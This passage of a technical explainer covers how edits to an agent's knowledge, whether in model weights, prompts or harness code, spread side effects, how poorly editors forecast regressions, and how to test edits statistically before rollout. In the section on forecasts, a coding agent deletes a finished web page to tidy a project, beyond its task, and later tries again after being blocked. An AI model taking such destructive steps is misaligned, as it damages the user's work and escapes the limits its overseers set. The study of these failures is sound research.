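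The design in *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* also stores its manual as code. Each procedure uses shared descriptions of the objects in the environment, and the system reruns every procedure after each update. This catches procedures that no longer run but misses those that still run and now give bad advice.

An experiment on robots suggests how to make the missing measurement. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes ten changes to a robot's memory system, each tested separately on the same sixteen tasks with 50 attempts per task. Tasks that didn't use the changed part of the memory served as controls. When the robot lost its record of the route, for instance, its success rate fell by 90 percentage points on one task and 46 on another, while changes on the control tasks were generally much smaller. Researchers could test a manual in the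 same way by rewording one entry and rerunning every task, including those in which the agent never looks up that entry.

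## Editing facts inside a model's weights

An agent's model also contains facts that are not in its context, such as who wrote a famous novel. Training stored these facts in the model's weights. Every task uses the same weights, so changing them is another way to edit shared knowledge.

Retraining a whole model to correct one fact is expensive. Knowledge editing instead changes a specific fact in the weights and tries to leave everything else alone. Researchers usually give each edit three tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give an example in which the edit teaches a model who the photographer Grete Stern married:

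- Recall: the model answers "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Horacio Coppola".
- Rewording: it gives the same answer to "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
- Locality: its answers to unrelated questions, such as when the clock tower in London was built, stay the same.

Most of these experiments use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and test them with single questions instead of whole tasks. But asking a model thousands of questions takes little compute, so researchers have studied the side effects of weight edits in more detail than those of text edits.

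### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

Researchers use "ripple effect" in two nearly opposite senses. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean the consequences that should follow from a new fact. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's football club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also change his league and country of residence.

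*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses "ripple effect" to mean accidental damage to other facts. A model can represent two unrelated facts in similar ways, so changing one also shifts the other. For example, correcting a political fact might change the model's answer to a question about music. Wang and colleagues report that even the best editing method of the time seriously affected 16.5% of unrelated facts.

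One edit can fail in both ways. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a model from 2021. On average, the methods updated only 63% of the related facts that should have changed and disturbed 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The 65% is much higher than 16.5%, probably because Huang and colleagues looked at facts close to the edit, such as the nationality of a player whose team had changed.

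### How a rank-one edit works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Newer methods outperform ROME, but many build on it. Its formula gives the size of the shift an edit causes elsewhere in the same layer.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and part of each layer works roughly like a lookup table. It turns the text read so far into a list of numbers called a key, k, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. The result, Wk, is the value stored under that key. When the model reads "Pierre Curie", the value carries information about him, such as his work in physics.

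To find where this happens, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name inside the model, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the model's internal numbers one place at a time. Restoring a single middle layer at the end of the name recovered up to 8.7 points.

Suppose someone wants the model to believe that Curie worked in medicine. ROME takes three steps.

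1. It runs the model on Curie's name after 50 random openings and averages the resulting keys. The average is k\*.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model name medicine as Curie's field but hardly changes how it completes "Pierre Curie is a".
3. It changes W so that k\* produces v\*, while the values of other keys change as little as possible.

The new matrix is

W + (v\* − Wk\*) (k\*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

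Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys the model produces when it processes ordinary text. ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia. The edit is rank-one because the added matrix is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

Multiplying the new matrix by some other key k shows how far the edit reaches. The value for k\* shifts by v\* − Wk\*, and the value for k shifts by a share of that amount:

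share = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose Curie's key is (2, 1) and the key of another physicist, Robert Millikan, is (0, 1). Suppose also that ordinary keys are spread evenly in all directions, so C has no effect on the share. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 and the bottom is 2² + 1² = 5, so Millikan's value receives a share of 0.2.

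Suppose the edit raises the score for "medicine" relative to "physics" by 10 points for Curie, and the effect on the scores is proportional. The same relative score then rises by 2 points for Millikan. If "physics" originally led by 3 points for Millikan, its probability falls from 95% to 73%, counting only these two answers, and it remains the top answer. If it led by only 1.5 points, its probability falls from 82% to 38% and the top answer changes to "medicine". In a real model, later layers can strengthen or weaken the shift, so the 20% share is exact for the edited layer but only a rough guide to the effect on the final answer.

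C reduces the share for the kinds of keys that ordinary text produces most. If ordinary keys vary twice as much in the second direction as in the first, the second entry of C is four times as large, and Millikan's share falls from 0.2 to about 0.06.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts. On GPT-2 XL, almost every edit passed the recall test, and the model gave the new answer to 96.4% of reworded questions. For similar subjects, it assigned the true answer a higher probability than the edited one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains part of the model on the new fact, lowered this figure to 40.4%. In the Curie example, two other methods also made the model describe Millikan as a medical scientist. With ROME, the model still described him as an astronomer, the same error it had made before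 the edit.

### RippleEdits and the consequences that edits missed

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether a model draws the right conclusions from a new fact, which ROME's tests did not check. One edit in the benchmark gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
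| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? (Prince founded it.) | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas Carminowe? | No, still Tyka Nelson |
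| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had passed the recall test, and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Models edited with three weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% correct, depending on the model and the set of facts. They nearly always answered correctly when a question used another name for the same person. But GPT-2 XL edited with ROME answered only 27% of the logical generalization questions correctly and 38% of each kind of compositionality question. It also scored only 38% on relation specificity, which means it got most of the subject's other facts wrong even though the edit should not have changed them.

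With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 54% for edits to randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for edits to popular ones, probably because more facts depend on popular subjects.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. When prompting failed on LLaMA, the model declined to answer in 71% of cases and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 18%. With ROME, these figures were 45% and 34.5%. An office agent that declines to answer will usually do less harm than one that gives a wrong answer.

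Editing through the prompt can work better or worse than editing the weights, depending on the model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *RIPPLECOT* that on RippleEdits, GPT-J scored 26% with "Imagine that" and 48% with ROME, while Vicuna-7B scored 82% with the prompt and 69% with ROME. Both approaches did badly on questions that required several steps, such as naming the citizenship of a book's author after an edit had changed the author. On one set of these questions, Vicuna-7B scored 21% with the bare prompt and 87% when the prompt also contained worked examples of the reasoning. Current models usually reason in steps without such examples, so they would probably need less help.

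### Predicting which facts will change

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to use gradients to predict which other facts an edit will change. A fact's gradient shows how much a small increase in each of the model's weights would raise or lower the probability the model assigns to that fact. If two facts have similar gradients, a change that strengthens one should also strengthen the other.

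The similarity between the gradients of an edited fact and a related fact correlated strongly with how well the related fact updated, with coefficients as high as 0.85. The correlation was not significant for facts that should have stayed the same, so gradient similarity was better at predicting where an edit would spread correctly than where it would do damage.

Gradient similarity also helps explain some odd mistakes. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian in the models' weights, they tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. The gradient for this answer resembled the edit's gradient more closely than the gradient for "Arabic" did. The models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", because a statement and its negation have very similar gradients. In contrast, a fact in English and the same fact in Chinese had almost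 unrelated gradients in a bilingual model, and edits in one language mostly failed in the other.

A newer measure, CLaRE, is better than gradient similarity at finding accidental damage (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026, *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*). It compares the model's internal representations of two facts at a single layer, the last one that seems to store facts. It requires no gradients and is 2.7 times as fast. In tests on 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, with five editing methods and three models, CLaRE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the disturbance, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity.

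These correlations may overstate how well CLaRE would work in everyday use. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain than with random pairs. For Llama 3, a layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper gives correlations of 0.62 to 0.71, lower than the 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison. CLaRE predicts how far the model's output shifts, and a large shift does not always change the answer.

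Baser and colleagues compared 11,427 facts with one another. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship was closely entangled with 1,257 other facts, many more than a person would think to check after editing that fact.

### Planning an edit together with its neighbors

Huang and colleagues try to control both kinds of ripple effect with a method called joint neighborhood optimization.

1. The software uses logical rules to list related facts that should change, and adds nearby facts that should stay the same.
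2. It calculates new values for all the changing facts together. It avoids very different values for facts with similar keys, since one matrix can't easily produce them. It also keeps shifts small for facts whose keys resemble those of a fact to be preserved.
3. It checks whether the planned values would produce the right answers, and refuses the edit if too many would not.
4. It changes the weights with an existing method, AlphaEdit, which uses only directions that a set of protected keys doesn't use.

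On 839 edits to Llama 3 8B, this method got 72.1% of logical generalization questions right, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method. It got 72.4% of relation specificity questions right, up from 58.7%. The edits themselves succeeded slightly less often than with the best alternative (96.2% compared with 99.2%), partly because the software rejected 3.7% of them.

Edits that spread too far and edits that didn't spread far enough had partly separate remedies. When Huang and colleagues removed the rule that keeps shifts small near preserved facts, relation specificity fell by 16 points and logical generalization by only one. Removing the rule about similar keys lowered logical generalization by 11 points and relation specificity by four.

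The method can account only for neighbors on its list. CLaRE's scores might connect a political fact with a musical one, which logical rules would not. Baser and colleagues suggest using the scores to choose which facts to protect, but they have not yet built this into an editing method.

A different approach is to teach the model more than the bare fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes training a model on stories that contain the new fact and on questions that require reasoning with it. Models trained this way reasoned with new facts better than models edited with competing methods, and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not fall.

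### Problems with the usual tests

Many published success rates for knowledge editing are too high. The usual recall test supplies each correct word of the answer before the model predicts the next. A model that gets the first word of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" wrong still receives "Massachusetts", which makes the rest easy to guess. The test also cuts the answer off at the correct length, which hides any later mistakes. When Yang and colleagues let an edited model answer freely and had another model judge the answers, the average success rate of six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports, and individual methods ranged from 1% to 61%.

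The locality test has a different fault, which is that it compares the edited model's answers with benchmark answers the model may never have given. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, before any edit, agreed with the benchmark's answers on only about 33% of 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a common benchmark. On the rest, the test can't show whether an edit preserved the model's original answer. The paper proposes comparing the model's output before and after the edit instead, and the definition of blast radius follows the same principle.

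### Thousands of successive edits

The damage can build up when a company makes many edits in sequence. If a hundred edits each give Millikan's key a share of 0.2, the shifts add up unless they cancel out. Yang and colleagues found that average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits.

Newer methods tolerate many more edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to make 10,000 edits one at a time. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, ignores earlier edits when it calculates a new one, so in the worst case the total change to the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits, so the worst case grows only with the logarithm of that number. Both methods failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits. The third method adjusts the weights after every edit to match the result of calculating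 all the edits so far together, which keeps the total change below a fixed limit.

With this method, another model, Qwen3-8B, recalled 98.8% of the edited facts after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Its MMLU score fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. This drop may amount to four questions, because all the reported scores for general ability are multiples of half a point, which suggests tests of about 200 questions.

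However, the locality score on CounterFact was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. These scores may be low partly because the model didn't give the benchmark's answers even before the edits. But it is still possible that a model keeps its general abilities while many facts near the edits change.

Other papers from 2026 also report thousands of edits without a collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's general ability depends on a few directions in its weight matrices, which repeated edits disrupt. Protecting these directions largely preserved that ability over as many as 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) also reports strong general performance after 20,000 edits.

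*EngramEdit* (2026) limits an edit's reach more directly. It changes only the numbers stored for selected short sequences of words, and avoids large changes to the numbers for sequences that appear in many texts. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although its score fell more on one that involves recognizing paraphrases.

### How weight edits compare with text edits

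Edits to weights and to shared text can both reach too far or not far enough. An edit has not reached far enough if a model updated with Messi's transfer still places him in France, or if an office agent that has learned about early closing on Fridays still promises refunds for five o'clock that day. A model that answers "Syria" to a question about language shows an edit reaching too far, as did Grok when it brought up South Africa in a conversation about baseball.

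Text is much easier to review than a model's weights. A colleague who reads the manager's line about irreversible steps may notice that it also covers invitations, which nobody could notice by reading a matrix of numbers.

Text is also easier to remove than a weight edit. Deleting an added line restores the old prompt exactly, although any notes the agent saved in the meantime remain. A company can reverse its latest weight edit by subtracting the change or loading a saved copy of the model. Removing one edit from the middle of a long series is harder because the software calculated the later edits from weights that already contained it.

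Engineers can calculate part of a weight edit's reach before making it. ROME's formula gives the share of the edit that would reach any other key. No comparable formula exists for a sentence in a system prompt, so [forecasting what it will break](#) has to rely on other evidence.

*Learning without training* (2025) shows mathematically that text in the context acts on part of a model like a change to that part's weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this change as rank-one, like a ROME edit. The change depends on the request as well as the text, so engineers would have to run the model on each request to calculate it, and that run would already give them the answer.

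## Whether an edit's side effects can be predicted

If the office manager knew in advance which tasks the line about irreversible steps would break, the company could check only those tasks. There is no formula for this like the one for weight edits, so the manager has to rely on judgment.

There are three main reasons to doubt that judgment can replace testing. A model reads all its text together, so an edit can affect tasks that seem unrelated to it. Whoever writes an edit is usually thinking about the failure it should fix, not about other tasks. When researchers compared forecasts of what would break with what actually broke, the forecasts were poor.

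Some side effects are easy to foresee, such as the trouble with the Monday report. The important measure is how many of the others a careful reader would miss.

### Changes that should make no difference

Even an edit that leaves a text's meaning unchanged can alter an agent's answers. Rong He measured this in the second experiment on playbook rewrites. The playbook had one general module and one for each of six kinds of question, such as arithmetic, dates and navigation. Ten copies differed from the original only in the whitespace of the general module. On 240 held-out questions, these copies changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by −0.4 to +1.7 percentage points, and that of another small model, Phi-4-mini, by −1.7 to +4.2 points (a net gain of ten questions at most).

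Chance explains little of this, because the models always picked their most likely next word, and repeating identical prompts changed only 2 of 180 outcomes. Nobody could have predicted the effect of the whitespace by reading the edit, since the instructions meant the same as before.

The same experiment tested whether an edit to one module affects only questions in that module's category. After a failure, the model rewrote either the whole playbook or only the module for the failed question's category. With Qwen3-4B, one-module edits broke 5.4% to 5.9% of the correct answers, depending on which failure the model saw, and whole rewrites broke 5.9% to 6.4%. With Phi-4-mini, one-module edits broke more than whole rewrites did (14.6% to 16.7%, compared with 12.8% to 14.4%). Much of that damage must have been in other categories, because each category made up about a sixth of the questions, and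 an edit that affected only its own category would have had to break nearly all of that category's correct answers to reach 15%.

Repairs depended more on where the edit was made. One version of the playbook contained a bad rule about rounding. When Qwen3-4B was shown a failure from another category and could rewrite the whole playbook, it repaired 8% of the answers that the rule had spoiled, compared with 65% when it could change only the arithmetic module.

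These models have about four billion parameters, and larger ones are probably less sensitive to whitespace. An edit may also leave most tasks unchanged, as happened with Wang and Qi's airline agent, but the tasks it does change may have no visible connection to the edited text.

### Whether separate effects add up

If the effects of edits added up, a company could test each edit once and predict the effect of any combination. Lin and colleagues examined whether they do, using the agent from their study of automatic harness editing. Their loop had changed four parts of a basic agent: its memory file, its tools, the control code around the model and the system prompt. They tested each changed part alone in the basic agent on the 89 command-line tasks.

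| Added to the basic agent | All 89 tasks | 4 easy | 55 medium | 30 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.7% | 87.5% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| Memory file | 75.3% | 50.0% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| Control code | 71.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| System prompt | 67.4% | 75.0% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Three of the additions helped on their own, and their gains sum to 11.1 points, but the full set gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues conclude that the parts interfere with each other. The memory file, the control code and the system prompt all push the agent to recheck its work before finishing, so an agent with all three uses steps on repeated checks. This could explain why the memory file alone did better on hard tasks than the full set.

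However, the totals are weaker evidence of interference than they seem. The sum of 11.1 points leaves out the system prompt, which is part of the full set and lowered success by 2.3 points on its own. Including it brings the sum to 8.8 points, which differs from the full set's 7.3 by about one task. On hard tasks, the tools, control code and system prompt each lowered success, and the four separate effects sum to almost zero. The full set gained 1.6 points there, so adding the effects gave roughly the right result.

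The scores for the single additions all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that the agent attempted each task only once. The loss of about two tasks with the system prompt could therefore be due to chance.

Excluding the four easy tasks, the largest gap is in the medium group, where the separate gains sum to 18.1 points and the full set gained 10.0. Part of this gap can be explained without interference, because when two additions each repair the same task, the sum counts that repair twice. To predict the effect of a combination, a company would have to know which tasks each edit repairs, which the change in the success rate doesn't show.

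### Edits written with one failure in mind

A manager who edits shared knowledge after a wrong refund may think only about refunds and miss the edit's effects on other tasks. Coding agents make a similar mistake when they change software. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests for changes to the same codebase. For every model, the most common first failure was carrying out the request but breaking something it didn't mention, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures.

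Of the 1,329 failures of this kind, 1,111 broke a feature that the agent itself had built for an earlier request, in a conversation it could no longer see. The agents also had no access to the tests that exposed the damage. These were edits to ordinary program code, where a careful reader can often trace which parts depend on each other. Dependencies in a prompt can't be traced this way, so the side effects of editing one are probably harder to predict.

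An edit may not fix the failure that prompted it. Rong He analyzed public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite agent code, usually their own. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. In one run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, but each version was tested only once, so some of these changes are due to chance. The results also may not apply to other systems, because this one used models from 2024, its instructions asked for general improvements, and the agent that wrote the code never saw the failure.

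One remedy is to make the editor consider all the tasks before editing. *SkillFocus* does this by reading every task's description and listing the abilities the tasks require. For 120 spreadsheet tasks, it found 34 abilities, and the average task needed two or three. For each revision, it chooses the ability with the most unsolved tasks and shows the editor how the agent handled tasks that need it.

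The first accepted edit to the spreadsheet skill was meant to help with 89 tasks that required the agent to write formulas into the right cells. It added an instruction to reopen the saved file and check the actual values in those cells. The edit repaired 42 of these tasks and broke 1. Among the other 31 tasks, it repaired 7 and broke 2. It makes sense that the edit also affected tasks it wasn't meant for, since checking a saved file is useful for almost any spreadsheet job.

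In another test, an edit to a skill for following writing instructions was meant to make the agent end each sentence with an emoji when asked. The score didn't change on the three tasks that required this, but it rose by 8.1 points on the other 86.

These side effects were mostly good, partly because *SkillFocus* accepts only edits that raise the average score on two separate sets of tasks. Targeting edits more precisely may not reduce the harmful side effects. Fang and colleagues found that it did not for most of the memory systems they studied.

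### Forecasts of repairs and regressions

The most direct way to test whether side effects can be predicted is to ask for a prediction and check it. In the loop built by Lin and colleagues, the editing model, GPT-5.4, attached a note to every edit listing the tasks the edit should fix and those it might break. In each of nine rounds, the software then reran all 89 tasks twice and compared the results with the notes.

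Two measures describe how good such a forecast is. Precision is the share of the named tasks that change. Recall is the share of the changed tasks that the forecaster named. Suppose the office manager names 10 of the company's 200 test tasks as likely to break. After the edit, 14 tasks break, including 4 of the 10. Precision is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and recall is 4 out of 14, or 29%. If the manager had picked 10 tasks at random, the expected precision would have been 7% (14 out of 200) and the expected recall 5% (10 out of 200).

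| GPT-5.4's forecasts | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

By these figures, the editor was about five times as good as chance at predicting repairs and about twice as good at predicting regressions. Over the nine rounds, it gave 43 warnings of a regression, and 5 were right. Another 40 regressions came without warning. Random guesses would have produced two or three correct warnings on average, and five or more about one time in ten, so the editor may have had no ability to predict regressions.

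The comparison with chance makes the forecasts of repairs look better than they were. Its baseline is random picks from all 89 tasks, but an edit can repair only a task that sometimes fails, and the editor had read reports on which ones did. The agent failed about a quarter of the time during these rounds. Random picks from the failing tasks would have had a precision of roughly 20% to 25%, so the editor's 33.7% was perhaps one and a half times as good as chance. Regressions can happen only to tasks that sometimes succeed, and limiting random picks to those tasks raises their precision to about 7.5%. With these baselines, the editor's advantage over chance was about the same for repairs and regressions.

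This also suggests why regressions are harder to find. There were about three times as many working tasks as failing ones, and any working task might break. Rerunning only the tasks the editor had flagged would have caught 5 of the 45 regressions.

Some of those 45 regressions were probably chance failures, which nobody can forecast. In the earlier office example, 6 of the 14 regressions would have happened without the edit, so even a perfect forecaster could have predicted only the other 8, a recall of 57%. If 25 of the 45 regressions in the study were due to chance, the editor would have predicted 5 of the remaining 20, or a quarter. About 35 of the 45 would have to be due to chance for its recall to match the 51% for repairs.

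That is possible, but chance failures can't account for the 38 warnings about tasks that didn't break. A few of these tasks may have become less reliable and still passed, but probably not most of them.

The editor could also wrongly predict a repair several times in a row. In one task, the agent had to set up a web server with a test page. Early edits added protections against deleting finished work, and the editor twice predicted that they would fix this task. The agent then built a working site and checked it, but deleted the page to tidy the project, using an override that the protections allowed. After a further edit blocked such deletions completely, the agent tried to delete the page again but couldn't, and it passed the task in both runs.

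### Newer models and trained editors

GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, and the results come from one series of edits. Other systems have since adopted the same kind of forecast. The editors in *HarnessX* (2026) and *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also have to name the tasks that each edit puts at risk. The second editor worked on coding agents for eight programming languages. Its forecasts were useful only because the next round of tests checked them. When it misdiagnosed a failure, the resulting edit usually didn't have the predicted effect, and the software reverted it.

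Yang and colleagues also found that the edits mainly prevented careless mistakes, such as submitting code that doesn't compile, and brought almost no benefit where agents rarely made them. Counting these mistakes before an edit gives a rough estimate of how much it could help, but doesn't show what it might break.

The evidence of foresight is better for the newest models, though it concerns a different kind of edit. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five models predict how proposed changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The models saw the current code, its score and the exact change. Across 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 76%. Opus 5.5's forecasts explained about half of the variation in the results (R²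 = 0.49). All five models underestimated the size of the effects, and their accuracy varied widely between programs.

This was easier than forecasting regressions. Each prediction concerned a single overall score, whereas a useful warning has to name the tasks that will break. Bansal and colleagues also asked for half of the changes to be designed to worsen the score. A forecaster may be able to recognize such proposals, but ordinary edits are always meant to help. Still, the three strongest models predicted better when they reasoned for longer, so longer reasoning may also improve forecasts of regressions.

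Another possibility is to train editors on the results of their edits. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, first asked several leading models to edit the code around a small agent. The gains were inconsistent, and on a simulated shopping site some edits made the agent worse. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write the edits. Its reward was the average change in the agent's performance over a batch of tasks, including tasks that had worked before, so an edit that broke one of those tasks lowered the reward. The trained model's edits raised the agent's average success rate on three benchmarks from 44.3% to 53.6%.

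The trained editor may have learned to avoid regressions, to make better repairs, or both, and the average doesn't separate these effects. It also didn't have to predict which tasks its edits would break. Its training relied on running the agent on every batch before and after an edit, so any skill it gained at choosing edits came from testing them.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, came closest to measuring what happens when an editor works without tests. They ran the loop from Lin and colleagues on a corrected version of the same 89 tasks. The editor could see what the agent had done but not whether it had passed. After several rounds, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, a loss of about five tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 69.9% to 71.4%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 59.4% to 61.3%.

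These are averages of two runs, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. When the loop used test results to keep the best version, all three models finished 0.5 to 3.1 points above where they started. Those gains are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues measured them on the same tasks the loop used to choose the version.

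## Testing an edit before rollout

The office company can't rely on a forecast of what the refund line will break. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the editing model did not predict 40 of 45 regressions, so the company has to run the agent with and without the line and compare the results. A test on a few hundred tasks will find large side effects but can easily miss small ones and those in rare kinds of task. The decision to accept or reject the edit may also depend on which rule the company uses to judge the results.

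### A test of the refund line

For the refund line, the test could go as follows.

1. The manager writes down what the edit should change and what it must not change. The agent should check with the customer before it pays a refund. It must still book a clearly requested slot without an extra question, and the managers must still get their report on Monday.
2. The company chooses target tasks (such as the refunds that went wrong), tasks from all three jobs that the agent already does well, and held-out tasks that nobody looks at while working on the wording.
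3. The software runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, at least three times each.
4. Someone lists the repairs and regressions, and reads the records of the regressions.
5. If the edit has several lines, the software repeats the test with one line removed at a time, to find out which line causes which change.
6. The manager accepts, rewrites or rejects the edit, following a rule chosen before the test.
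7. The company gives the new version to a few customers first.
8. It keeps the old version ready so that it can switch back quickly.

Writing down the requirements first makes it harder to excuse an unwelcome result later, and it helps identify what to test. For example, a manager who has to list what must stay the same will probably think of the Monday report, which has no customer to confirm anything with.

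In the third step, both versions should run on the same day, because the services that host models vary over time. Fang and colleagues sent one model the same prompt five times at temperature zero and got five different outputs on one day and two on another.

Removing one line at a time can miss a cause when two lines have the same effect. If the prompt also says "Always check with the customer first", removing the refund line may change nothing, and the manager would wrongly conclude that the line is harmless. Each removal also needs its own full test.

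Reverting an edit doesn't undo refunds already paid or delete notes the agent has saved, so the company should record when each version was live and which irreversible steps the agent took under it.

### Paired comparison

When both versions attempt the same tasks, the company can compare each task with itself. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being easier than others. Only tasks that changed outcome count in the comparison. If the edit had no effect, a changed task would be equally likely to be a repair or a regression, like a coin toss. With f repairs and b regressions, the test statistic is

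z = (f − b) / √(f + b)

The z-score gives the difference between repairs and regressions in standard deviations. For 12 repairs and 4 regressions, z = (12 − 4)/√(12 + 4) = 2. Sixteen coin tosses produce 12 or more heads 3.8% of the time, so the edit probably helps on balance. But it still breaks four tasks that used to work, and z doesn't measure whether those four matter more than the 12 repairs.

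In the earlier example, the refund line had 20 repairs and 14 regressions, which gives z = 1.03. An edit with no effect would do at least this well about one time in five.

To reduce the effect of chance, the company can count only stable changes, where every run of the old version succeeds and every run of the new version fails, or the reverse. But this often misses tasks that have become less reliable. With two runs per version, a booking task whose chance of success falls from 90% to 60% counts as a stable regression only 13% of the time (0.9² × 0.4²).

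### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose an edit lowers the success rate from 70% to 67%, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting this. It also wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version gets its own separate set of tasks, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the number depends on the share repaired, u, and the share broken, v:

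n = [1.96√(u + v) + 0.84√(u + v − (v − u)²)]² / (v − u)²

If an edit repairs 2% of tasks and breaks 5%, the test needs about 610 tasks, less than a sixth as many. A test on the office company's 200 tasks would detect this three-point fall only 36% of the time.

Chance flips raise the number of tasks needed. In the office, 3% of tasks flip in each direction without an edit. If these flips add to the edit's own effects, 5% of tasks appear repaired and 8% appear broken, and the company needs about 1,130 tasks for the test. Repeated runs help because they average out some of the flips.

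Repeated runs can't reveal damage to a kind of task that the test set doesn't contain. If 1% of the agent's work is rescheduling group bookings, a random set of 200 tasks has a 13% chance of including none (0.99²⁰⁰). The company would need 299 random tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one, and one task is little evidence about the type. The company can test rare types with fewer runs by choosing, say, ten tasks of every known type and weighting the results by how often each type occurs, but this misses any type it doesn't know exists.

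### Rules for accepting an edit

Many automatic loops keep any edit that raises the score on a fixed set of tasks. ZayxShawn (2026) tested this rule in *PACE* with small models that solve school mathematics problems. In each round, another model proposed one edit to the system prompt, and the loop kept it if it raised the score on 40 problems. ZayxShawn then used 120 separate problems to check whether each accepted edit had really helped.

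In one experiment where no large improvement was available, the loop still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on the separate problems. The smallest model ended 4.9 points below its starting score. The rule's main fault is that it accepts edits whose scores rose only by luck. It also accepts an edit no matter how many tasks it breaks, as long as it repairs more.

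#### Paired acceptance and repair rounds

Fang and colleagues added a stricter rule to MemPro, one of the self-editing memory systems they had studied. Their software tests each version twice and counts only stable repairs and regressions. It accepts an edit if z is at least 1, a threshold they call a design choice rather than a significance test. One stable repair with no regressions meets this threshold, as do 10 repairs with 6 regressions.

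If an edit repairs some questions and breaks others, it first goes through a repair round. The coding model sees which questions changed and tries to narrow the edit so it keeps the repairs and undoes the damage. It is not allowed to write special cases for particular questions. The software then applies the acceptance rule to the original edit and the narrowed one. The coding model also receives a record of which failures are stable, so it doesn't try to fix failures that happened by chance.

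In the first run, seven narrowed edits averaged 4.3 stable repairs and 1.0 stable regressions, compared with 4.1 and 2.7 for the originals. In another run, where the coding model was also given the stage of the memory system that had caused each failure, the rule accepted none of its nine narrowed edits.

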